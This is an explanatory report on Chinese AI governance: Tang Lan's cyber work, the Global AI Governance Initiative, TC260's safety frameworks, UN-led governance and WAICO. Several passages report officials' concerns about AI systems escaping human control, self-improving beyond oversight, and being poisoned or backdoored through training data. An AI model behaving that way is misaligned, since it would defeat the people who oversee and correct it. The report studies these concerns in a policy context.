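# Tang Lan on AI security governance and China's Global AI Governance Initiative

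## Who is Tang Lan, and what has she said about AI?

Tang Lan (唐岚) is a Chinese specialist in cyber and information security. In 2016 she was deputy director of an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing that studies foreign affairs. Her known English-language publications, from 2010 and 2016, are about conflict between states in cyberspace.

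AI became a major subject of Chinese diplomacy some years later. In October 2023 China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative"), a short statement of principles on how states should develop and regulate AI together. Chinese analysts of cyber policy have written about it since, and Tang's background would make her an obvious person to join them. But searches of the open web in Chinese and English found no article, interview or speech of hers on AI. She may well have written something the searches missed, because many Chinese academic journals are in subscription databases and researchers at state think tanks also write papers for officials that are never published. Without such a text, we can't say what she thinks of the Initiative, or what part she wants the United Nations or the United States to play in AI governance, since her views may differ from those of the government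 or her colleagues.

### Her work on cyberspace

The earlier of her two known projects is *Global Cyber Deterrence* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2010), a policy paper for the EastWest Institute, an American think tank. It discusses how states might deter attacks on computer networks, which means convincing attackers beforehand that they would lose more than they gained. This is harder online than with missiles, partly because the victim may not know who attacked. The institute asked experts from China, the United States, Russia, India and Norway what an effective system would need, and Tang and her co-author Zhang Xin were the Chinese contributors. The institute endorsed none of the proposals and called the exercise a first step in building trust, so the paper is closer to a collection of national views than to an agreed position.

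In April 2016 Tang and Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote the cyberspace chapter of *U.S.-China Relations in Strategic Domains* (Tanner, Wang and colleagues, 2016), which also paired an American and a Chinese author on maritime security and on nuclear weapons. They then adapted the chapter for War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, as *Can the United States and China De-Conflict in Cyberspace?* (Segal and Tang, 2016). China had promised in September 2015 not to engage in cyber-enabled economic espionage, the theft of commercial secrets by hacking. In *Reducing and Managing U.S.-China Conflict in Cyberspace*, a blog post with the same title as the chapter, Segal noted that security firms had seen fewer Chinese intrusion attempts since then, but that plenty of sceptics remained.

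Two months after the chapter came out, Tang spoke on a panel in Beijing with Li Bin and Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. *Ensuring Strategic Stability and Prosperity in Cyberspace* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2016) discussed whether existing international law covers cyber operations, and how to tell a state's hackers from independent ones. Panelists placed cyber attacks between economic sanctions and conventional war, and warned that they could escalate because states had not settled the rules. Carnegie attributed these points to the panel as a group, so any one of them may not have been Tang's. The event page lists her as deputy director of CICIR's Institute of Information and Societal Development at the time. Her present post is unclear.

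All of this work is for foreign readers and listeners, and most of it is joint. A text that a Chinese and an American analyst both sign shows what both could accept, which may be much less than either believes. The work is also weak evidence of Tang's views on AI, because someone who worried about escalation between hackers in 2016 could later take almost any position on how to govern language models.

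(Anyone looking for more of her work will run into other people. The palaeographer Tang Lan, 唐兰, has a name that differs by one character, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University does write about AI governance.)

### CICIR

Western writers on Chinese intelligence commonly describe CICIR as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. If they are right, CICIR's researchers probably have better access to officials than most university scholars, and their public writing is unlikely to differ much from official policy. Even so, the researchers are not necessarily intelligence officers, and their articles are not necessarily statements by the ministry.

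The link may also matter less than it seems to. Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in person, and researchers at any Chinese state institute have strong reasons not to attack it in print. Foreign readers therefore have about as much reason to discount praise for it from CICIR as from a provincial academy. The dangers an author picks out, and what the author wants done about them, are usually more informative than the praise.

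CICIR has worked on AI as an institution. It was one of the fifteen bodies behind the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), alongside universities, a government-linked telecommunications academy and the People's Public Security University, which trains police. In January 2026, CICIR scholars joined a forum on AI and international security at Tsinghua University. The themes included the military use of AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS, 2026).

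Li Yan, executive director of CICIR's Institute of Science, Technology and Cybersecurity, wrote directly about the Initiative in a contribution to *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a set of five commentaries from the China Social Science Network, an academic website. Li argues that governing AI means balancing development against security. For AI to serve people, Li says, someone must prevent its risks, which include ethical problems as well as technical faults. Li adds that nobody knows where the technology is heading, and that people should treat a risk they cannot foresee as a high one.

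Li divides the risks into those that arise from the technology, its applications, the rules, and the effect of the whole process on society. Because each level has its own problems, Li wants strategists, officials, academics and companies to judge them together, and wants government departments to work on technical standards, evaluations and rules for content. Li also warns against a winner-takes-all outcome that widens the gap between rich and poor countries, and urges developing countries to engage with AI early. Li cites China's work within the UN and its attendance at the British-hosted AI summit as signs of openness. Li does not mention the United States by name.

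Li's piece is short and rather general. Li gives no case in which development and security conflict, so a reader can't tell which would take priority. Tang has worked at the same think tank on related subjects, but she is not a co-author of the piece.

### The word *anquan*

The "security" in Li's title is *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security and so complicates any English account of Chinese AI policy. The word appears in the Chinese terms for both "seat belt" and "Ministry of State Security". English writers on AI tend to separate the two ideas, mostly using "safety" for protection against accidents and systems that escape human control, and "security" for protection against attackers, thieves and hostile states. A translator has to choose between them, and the choice can make the same Chinese author sound like a worried computer scientist or a defence official.

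*Anquan* can be correctly translated as either "security" or "safety", and translators have not chosen consistently. In the English version of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative*, states should put "equal emphasis on development and security", where the Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, has *fazhan* (development) and *anquan*. The same two nouns appear in the Chinese name of the network that China set up as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, which means roughly "China AI development and *anquan* research network". Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, used that name at an event in Paris, as CISS reported in *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). In English the network, which Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied for Carnegie, is called the China AI Safety and Development Association. The English name translates *anquan* as "safety" and puts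 it first, probably with foreign safety institutes in mind.

Older translations can mislead in the other direction. DigiChina's translation of excerpts from an *AI Security White Paper* (2019) describes people worrying about the "security issues" of AI, in a passage that mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Most English readers would call those safety issues. Some translators now write "safety/security", which is awkward but keeps both readings open.

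Even within Li's commentary, the Chinese word *anquan* requires more than one English translation. It is "security" in the title but "safe" a few paragraphs later, where Li asks whether the technology itself is safe. By the end, it refers to the security and stability of the world.

Chinese writers do distinguish accidents from attacks. Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writing in the same set of commentaries, divides *anquan* risks into unintentional and intentional ones, and argues that technical measures can prevent the first kind but won't solve the second. This is close to the English distinction between safety and security, but it uses adjectives instead of two nouns. Lang also distinguishes objective from subjective threats, which English writers do less often. A country with strong defences may not feel threatened by the same danger that alarms a weaker one. On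 this view, building up a country's own capacity is part of the answer to AI risk, and Lang says that a country with enough capacity can embrace risk instead of fearing it.

Tang's field had this translation problem before AI did. *Xinxi anquan* literally means "information security", which an English-speaking engineer would take to mean protecting data and networks from unauthorized access. The Chinese term covers what people read and post online as well as whether the network works. In its summary of Tang's 2016 panel, Carnegie put the term next to "Internet use governance" and listed it as a matter on which China and the United States still disagreed, though both had accepted UN norms on cybersecurity. Li's request for rules on content, in an essay about AI risk, fits the same broad usage.

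If an essay by Tang on *rengong zhineng anquan* (AI *anquan*) turns up, its title will not show whether she is writing about AI systems escaping human control, hacking or false news. A reader would have to check which harms she lists and whom she expects to prevent them.

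## What does the Global AI Governance Initiative say about development and security?

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The forum brings together governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme, many of them from developing countries. Britain was due to host its AI Safety Summit two weeks later, and Huang thinks the timing helped China set the tone (*Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*). The week after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN sent the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

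### The text

The Initiative is a non-binding document of about two pages, with a short introduction and eleven recommendations. It starts with human benefit, calling on states to take a "people-centered approach", aim to increase human wellbeing, and use AI against problems such as climate change. It also asks them to respect "the rights and interests of humanity", a collective phrase; a Western text would probably say "human rights". Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, another contributor to *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance*, traces the idea to an old Chinese principle that the state should serve the people. Lu says it also draws on Western debate about human rights, but rejects using those rights as a weapon.

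On sovereignty, China wants anyone who supplies AI to another country to obey that country's laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's "social systems". Huang thinks this reflects the fears about losing control that Chinese policymakers voiced after the release of ChatGPT.

The military clause is weak because it doesn't ban or limit any weapon. Under the clause, countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent and responsible with military AI. States should also work together against misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups.

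Much of the Initiative's political content is in its clause on equal rights, which says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should be able to develop and use AI. China asks for shared knowledge and open-source technology, and opposes exclusive groups, "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures". An editor's note in Huang's article called the open-source request awkward, because China had recently blocked Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models.

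The clause on testing is the closest to Western safety proposals. It says states should grade AI systems by risk, test them, and manage each grade differently. It also says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The clause does not specify who would do the testing or what result would keep a system off the market.

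In one clause each on privacy, bias and ethics, China calls for laws to protect personal data, for developers to avoid discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and for ethical review with clear lines of responsibility. Few governments would object to these proposals. Huang notes that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have ruled out its own practices, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the proposals.

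The other clauses cover consensus among states, the use of AI to control AI risks, and the need to give developing countries more say in the rules and more help building their own capacity. The last clause also supports UN talks on an international AI institution.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published the text in Chinese and English, and the two differ in a few places that matter:

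| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 社会安全 | the safety or security of society | "social security" |
| 利用人工智能技术优势 | using an advantage in AI technology | "using AI technologies" |
| 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development | "to obstruct other countries from developing AI" |
| 制造发展壁垒 | creating barriers to development | "creating barriers" |
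| 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | maliciously cutting off the global AI supply chain | "disrupting the global AI supply chain" |

The "security" in "social security" is *anquan* again, so the phrase doesn't refer to pensions. In the sovereignty clause, the Chinese wording is about countries that are ahead in AI, while the English covers anybody. The most important difference is probably that the English omits "maliciously". Under the Chinese wording, a state that restricts exports can reply that it means no malice, but the English leaves less room for that defence. China might want to use it for its own restrictions.

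Huang notices that this English text uses "security" where earlier official ones used "safety", and suggests that China may be moving towards more practical concerns. A translator's choice seems like weak evidence for this, since the Chinese word is the same.

### Why a lack of development counts as a danger

Lu uses "equal emphasis on development and security" to mean that each depends on the other. A country can lose what development has brought it if it lacks security, and if it doesn't develop, its government falls behind the technology and can no longer regulate it.

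Part of this is true by definition. Lang Ping, whose commentary appears alongside Lu's, appeals to the "overall national security concept", Xi's doctrine that economic and technological weakness are national security problems just as military weakness is. By that definition, a country with little AI has a security problem.

A lack of development can also cause insecurity, because a country without computing power and trained people can't properly test the foreign models it buys or defend itself against hackers who use AI. This fits Lang's point that the same danger looks worse to a country with weak defences. The policy scholar Xiao Qian, in *AI全球治理,应追求“两翼齐飞”* (roughly, "Global AI governance should fly on two wings"), lists the areas where developing countries are held back: computing power, data, algorithms, talent and investment. Xiao, writing in 2024, counts China among the countries still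 following others in core AI capabilities.

If capacity protects a country, then whoever withholds it makes that country less safe. On this reasoning, monopolies are threats because they leave buyers dependent on a supplier who could cut them off, and coercive measures are threats because they do cut buyers off. Lu adds that exclusive groups, such as the AUKUS defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, magnify the risks of AI because they hinder a truly global system of governance.

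The argument is stronger for defensive capacity, such as the ability to test models or repair software, than for building the most powerful models. A country that trains one may get better cyber defences, but it also creates another system that could escape control or help somebody build a weapon, and people in other countries share that risk. So the argument supports sharing tests and expertise more clearly than it supports an equal right to build any model.

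### An example: chip export controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi's speech. The Initiative names no country, but Huang reads the equal-rights clause as a response to these controls. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, had already accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs to pursue technological hegemony.

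If Washington refuses to let a Chinese company buy several thousand of these chips, the company has to train smaller models or pay more for worse hardware. China also learns that a foreign government can interrupt its supply of something its economy needs. China can then object under both the development and security parts of the principle, calling the refusal a threat to its security as well as a commercial injury.

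The American government would reply that the same chips can train systems for weapons or hacking, so refusing to sell them is a security measure. The Initiative partly supports that reply, since in it China asks major countries to be prudent with military AI. But if a seller honestly believes that a buyer will put the chips to military use, the military clause is a reason to refuse and the equal-rights clause is a reason to sell, and the text doesn't rank the two. Under the Chinese version, the dispute would depend on whether the refusal was malicious, and the two governments are unlikely to agree on that.

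Both sides also treat strength in AI as part of national security, so each can describe the other's gains as a danger.

### The Ministry of State Security's list

On 16 November 2023 the Ministry of State Security published an article on the messaging app WeChat. Akin's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) translates its title as "How to Resolve the National Security Challenges Brought by Artificial Intelligence". The ministry thought AI might soon fundamentally change China's security situation.

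China's Ministry of State Security began its warning about AI with data, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology* (2023). AI needs huge amounts of data, some of it sensitive, and a leak could harm individuals and the state. AI could also help hackers attack chosen targets unnoticed. Attackers could "poison" a system by slipping false material into its training data, which might make a smart car crash or spread "negative thoughts" among the public. The ministry also worried that AI would replace workers and that people would use it to start a financial panic.

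It warned that autonomous weapons could help conceal who had launched an attack, as Global Times reported in *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023).

Almost everything on this list is something people do with AI or to it. Neither newspaper's account mentions a system that escapes human control, although the Initiative had raised human control a month earlier. The ministry wanted clearer laws and more international cooperation, but it also saw getting ahead in AI as part of the answer to AI's dangers, and wanted China to seize "the strategic initiative of AI development".

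In September 2026 the minister, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly set up a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

### Li Yan's defence of the balance

Li Yan of CICIR is less concerned with foreign enemies. In the May 2024 commentary, Li responds to uncertainty about the technology by saying that government departments should stay open and flexible, pay attention to feedback, and feel their way forward. Li treats the balance between development and security less as a formula than as a process of moving steadily and correcting course as problems appear.

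Li also wrote a more academic article, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2024). It separates why AI matters to national security from how to protect security in practice, and Li's answer to the second question is to build capacity. Li adds that practice has moved ahead of theory and that useful frameworks for analysis are scarce. These views are Li's and are not evidence of Tang Lan's.

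Trial and error is sensible when mistakes are small and reversible, but it is harder to defend for the unforeseeable risks that worry Li, because the first serious mistake might do irreversible harm.

### Which side yields?

One objection to "equal emphasis" is that it provides no way to choose between development and security when they conflict. For example, if a company has a model ready for release but its testers want six more months, it can't both release the model now and wait for the tests.

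Lu would presumably reply that development and security support each other. That may be true over twenty years but may still not help with this release. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, accepts that the balance is difficult and proposes safety measures at every stage, from early design to emergency response. These measures would reduce the number of conflicts, but some would remain.

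China's domestic rules are a better guide to the Initiative than the slogan. In November 2023 an official of the Cyberspace Administration proposed using the Initiative to guide Chinese standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published safety frameworks in 2024 and 2025 to implement the Initiative. It published a third on 14 September 2026, Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

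TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats the phrase about equal emphasis on development and security, then comes close to ranking them. It calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and the prevention of safety risks the "starting point and end point" of governance. This could mean that development takes precedence, or that safety is the purpose of governance. "First priority" is also a stock Party phrase for economic growth, so it may not reflect a new decision about AI.

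In the framework, TC260 expresses much more concern about loss of control than the Ministry of State Security appeared to have in 2023. It writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will go beyond human control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and an appendix covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Chinese policymakers still largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This may be why they see no contradiction in warning about AI while promoting it.

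TC260 also wants regulators to grade risks and match their measures to the grade. This is China's best answer to the objection so far, because it would put development first when the danger is small and security first when it is large. But it only settles the hard cases if someone can order a company to stop, and TC260 can't do that because it is a standards committee.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the internet regulator, says China still lacks routine professional testing of training data for contamination, open-source components for backdoors, and models' safeguards for strength. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a state cyberspace research institute, praises regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that let companies make and correct mistakes.

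The binding rules are older and mostly cover other subjects. Yao lists the laws on personal information and data security, and the measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration enforced rules of this kind in 2026, when it penalized apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark for large models that is meant to address problems such as data leaks and invented answers.

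In November 2026 Chinese officials described plans for further legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, with safety standards covering AI from development to use. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, includes no text or timetable for the legislation.

The answer seems to depend on which kind of *anquan* is at stake. Rules on online content have legal force, and companies are penalized for breaking them. Warnings about powerful models escaping control are now strong, but they are backed mostly by guidance. The clearest test would be whether a regulator would hold back a leading Chinese model because of that risk, even if this significantly harmed the developer. The penalties Mills reports fall far short of that.

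## Why does China want the United Nations to lead, and what has come of it?

Since issuing the Initiative, Chinese officials have settled on the phrase "main channel" (主渠道) for the role they want the UN to play in AI governance. Tang Lan is not known to have written on the subject, but two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), defend the idea at length in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程* (roughly, "Global AI governance with the UN as its 'main channel'").

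They want the UN to connect the many bodies that now deal with AI and bring their rules into line, with the cooperation of governments and companies. This is a fairly modest ambition, because they don't propose giving the UN exclusive authority or the power to compel anyone, so it could not order a company to withdraw a dangerous model.

### The case for the UN

The first argument for UN leadership is that almost every state is a member, and each member has one vote in the General Assembly. AI will affect countries that build none of it, so on this view they should have a say in the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who could be expected to favor a leading role for the UN, made the same point in Shanghai in July 2026: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), a state-media commentary, quotes the remark with approval.

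Wide membership is also supposed to make rules legitimate, because governments are more willing to follow rules they helped to write. Jiang and Jiang have some evidence for this. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics is not binding, but Tanzania used it as a framework for its national AI strategy, and Colombia's Constitutional Court cited it in a ruling on the use of generative AI in the courts. So UN texts can influence countries that are still writing their own rules, even without enforcement. These examples don't show whether such texts can influence the United States or China, where companies build most of the strongest models.

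Another complaint is that small groups of mostly rich countries set the rules for AI. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich, adopted the first intergovernmental AI principles in 2019, and the G7 has its own "Hiroshima process" on AI. Developing countries mostly encounter such rules later, as buyers of the technology. According to Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, another Fudan publication, without better cooperation these countries may remain suppliers of data, customers, and followers of rules made by others. In November 2026 the state newspaper Economic Daily still called their representation in AI governance seriously inadequate.

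Including more countries would also change what the meetings discuss. Xiao (2026) writes in *China's vision for global AI governance* that for many developing countries, AI in hospitals, schools and farming is more pressing than debates over governing frontier models. Xiao counts this in favour of China's approach. Someone who thinks the most capable models could cause a catastrophe might accept all of this and still worry that a forum of 193 states would spend too little time on those models.

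### The objections

Jiang and Jiang accept much of what the critics say. So many governments can reach consensus only by leaving out the subjects on which they disagree most. The Assembly passed a resolution on military AI in December 2024, but its other AI texts barely mention the subject, and its two new AI bodies deal only with civilian uses. Starting with civilian AI makes agreement easier, but Jiang and Jiang worry that the result will be too limited to be effective if the process stops there.

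Enforcement is weak as well. Most UN texts on AI are guidelines, and it is often unclear whether anyone has acted on them. Binding treaties on biological weapons and racial discrimination exist, but the UN has no clear policy on applying them to AI that helps design a pathogen or to an algorithm that discriminates. Responsibility for AI is also scattered across the UN system, and its parts sometimes duplicate each other's work.

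Smaller groups don't always do better than the UN. The OECD's principles are voluntary too, and the G7 can't bind China. But the EU has passed a binding AI law for its members, and Jiang and Jiang count eighteen signatories to a binding European convention on AI, human rights and democracy. Like-minded governments can evidently go further than the whole UN has, but their agreements cover fewer countries.

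American opposition may do more damage than slowness. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Jiang and Jiang think the UN needs the countries that are ahead in AI because it depends on its members for money, staff and technical help. Without American cooperation, UN rules on frontier models would not cover several of the companies they were mainly meant for.

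A further objection is that China would gain from UN leadership. Developing countries are a majority in the Assembly, and many support China's position. Some also buy its technology. Yao and colleagues describe a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and Jiang and Jiang mention Chinese infrastructure deals with the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Brazil. Weak UN rules would also do China little harm, since its own regulators would stay in charge at home.

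This objection seems right about China's interests, but it doesn't refute the case for the UN. Poorer countries have their own reasons for wanting a vote, whoever else benefits. China doesn't control the Assembly either. The United States led the first AI resolution there in March 2024, before it changed its policy. Assembly resolutions are generally not binding, so a friendly majority gives China diplomatic support against export controls but doesn't force Washington to lift them.

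### From the 2024 resolution to the Geneva Dialogue

China led the next resolution, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. In it, the Assembly called on the UN system to do more to help countries, especially developing ones, build their own AI capacity. That September, China published its own ten-action plan and ran a first training seminar in Shanghai with the UN. China and Zambia later set up a group of supportive countries at the UN.

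Also in September 2024, an advisory body to the Secretary-General finished its report on AI. It found three gaps in global governance: representation, coordination and implementation, according to China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026). China's argument for the UN is mostly about representation. The other two resemble the weaknesses Jiang and Jiang identify in the UN itself.

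On 26 July 2025, three days after Washington published an AI action plan about American leadership, China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, said in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025) that the purpose was to turn agreed principles into "concrete actions". The plan puts more weight on practical cooperation than the Initiative does. Xiao lists training, technical exchanges and common standards among its main subjects, and Ma mentioned AI's energy use and environmental impact. The plan formally endorses the UN as the main channel, but as a Chinese plan it doesn't oblige other governments to do anything.

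The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines, who assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy. Neither body can make binding rules, inspect companies or impose penalties.

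The panel could still matter. Jiang and Jiang note that researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had advised the UN to issue regular reports like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Such reports can't make governments act, but they can make it harder for them to dispute the basic facts. The Dialogue has even less formal power and depends on governments finding something they are willing to agree on.

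The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed the panel's preliminary findings. More detailed assessments are due later. Xiao, who was in Geneva for other meetings that month, took one message in particular from the panel, that the "AI divide" is increasingly about who can shape the technology, not just who has access to it. This is close to China's own diagnosis. It carries more weight coming from an international panel than from a Chinese ministry, but that doesn't mean the UN can close the divide.

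Yao and colleagues think the new bodies have consolidated the UN's position as the principal channel. That seems premature after one meeting and a set of preliminary findings, and with the United States opposed to global AI governance.

### WAICO

On the day China released the Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang also proposed another institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, on 16 July 2026, just days after the Geneva meeting, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, but the United States did not. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* reported that Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries also signed.

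Xi Jinping addressed the accompanying conference the next day. According to China Today, he repeated the Initiative's position that AI must always remain under human control, and recognised the UN's central role. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security so far that one country puts its own security above everyone else's. Listeners would have thought of US chip controls even without him naming the United States. His promises to developing countries were more specific: 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, AI centres run with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

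Eight more countries, among them Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, state broadcaster CCTV reported. By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. On 9 November China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs was still describing the work of getting WAICO into operation, although China Today had written that it was "officially established" in July.

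WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. According to CCTV's report on its future work, it is to help developing countries build AI capacity, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in AI governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions.

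CCTV describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. Nobody has announced that WAICO can inspect laboratories or stop a model's release. That probably made the agreement easier to sign, but it also means that WAICO, as officials describe it, would do little to stop a company in a member country from building something dangerous.

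### Does WAICO help the UN or compete with it?

Chinese officials say WAICO helps the UN. In July 2025 Ma promised that it would "complement the efforts of the U.N." and its agencies, and he repeated the point at the UN that September. The founding agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the signing, which suggests he didn't consider WAICO a rival, although any secretary-general has reasons to stay on good terms with a permanent member of the Security Council.

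There is also a practical argument for WAICO, since the scientific panel writes assessments and the Dialogue holds discussions, and neither will train an official in Laos to test the software the government buys. If WAICO does this, it will carry out part of the 2024 resolution. But UN agencies already do some of this work. Jiang and Jiang cite a July 2025 count of 729 AI projects across 53 UN bodies. WAICO could add money and Chinese engineers to that effort or run a parallel one.

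Ma's own speech offers some evidence that WAICO competes with the UN. Ma said that China would use WAICO to coordinate countries' rules and technical standards and gradually form "a broadly agreed global AI governance framework", which sounds a lot like the job of the UN Dialogue. Earlier the same month, BRICS leaders, including China's, had rejected fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and called for the UN to remain at its centre. Jiang and Jiang warn that forums outside the UN can draw members' attention away from it. They are writing about the EU, the OECD and the G7, but their reasoning applies equally to WAICO.

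A conflict looks most likely over standards, because the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already writes technical standards for AI in fields such as driving. If WAICO's members adopted a common test for medical AI based on Chinese practice, a Chinese supplier that had passed it at home could sell more easily in dozens of countries, while a foreign competitor might have to change its product. Ma said openly that China hoped to use its "first mover advantage". Members would still be free to work with other countries and organisations, according to CCTV, so they might accept more than one set of tests.

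So far WAICO looks more like a supplement to the United Nations than a rival, but it has barely begun to work, so this is weak evidence. Who pays for it and how its members vote may matter more than the promises in its founding agreement. If China supplies most of the money and staff, other members may find it hard to turn down Chinese proposals, even with equal votes.

China's argument about membership also counts against WAICO, whose 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's total. By that reasoning, their rules would have less legitimacy than the Assembly's. China can fairly reply that, unlike the G7, it has invited every country to join. But if the United States and the EU stay out, WAICO will have much the same problem as the clubs China criticises, though different countries will be missing.

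## How do these views compare with Western AI safety debate?

Western researchers and governments disagree with each other on AI safety about as much as any of them disagrees with Beijing, so a comparison has to be with particular researchers or governments.

Several prominent researchers fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel and Turing laureate, told a Shanghai conference in July 2025 that AI might soon surpass humans and threaten their survival. Yoshua Bengio, who also won a Turing Award, has argued for controlling the most capable models much as governments control nuclear technology. Other Western academics think that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as algorithmic discrimination.

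The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates others according to their risk. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing. The law doesn't cover military AI.

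The US government wants much less regulation. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. His administration also rejects central control of AI by international bodies.

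Tang Lan can't be placed among these positions because her known work is about conflict in cyberspace and doesn't address any of the four questions below. The Chinese answers therefore all come from other people.

### Which risks come first?

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, an outside adviser to China's cabinet, describes AI risk in terms that Hinton or Bengio could largely accept. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology (2026), he sorted AI risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole. He called loss of control "the most concerning". He worries about models that keep improving themselves without human engineers, because nobody would know how capable they might become. He also noted that people in the industry are asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked whether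 a pause could work, he went back to describing the danger without answering.

Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, is blunter. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing that month, he said there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

Zhang Xin gives loss of control less prominence in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权* (roughly, "How to keep a firm grip on the initiative in AI governance"), an opinion piece for the news site Huanqiu. Zhang lists biased algorithms, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, job losses and ethical failures before getting to it. The order of a list is weak evidence, but most of these items would look familiar to a European regulator. (Tang's co-author in 2010 was also called Zhang Xin. The name is common, and nothing shows that they are the same person.)

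Dong Ting of CISS, Tsinghua's security studies centre, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that countries define AI risk partly to suit themselves. Dong writes that the United States talks about "existential risks" from "frontier models", which makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential to controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, where it can build on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a "global public good", which challenges Western dominance. Dong thinks companies do the same when they promote the safety methods they are good at.

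The American part of this fits researchers and companies better than it fits Trump's government. A country can also have selfish reasons for stressing a real danger, so its motives don't settle whether the danger is real. Dong accepts this, and says that technical research and emergency plans are needed whoever wins the argument over definitions.

### Who should make the rules?

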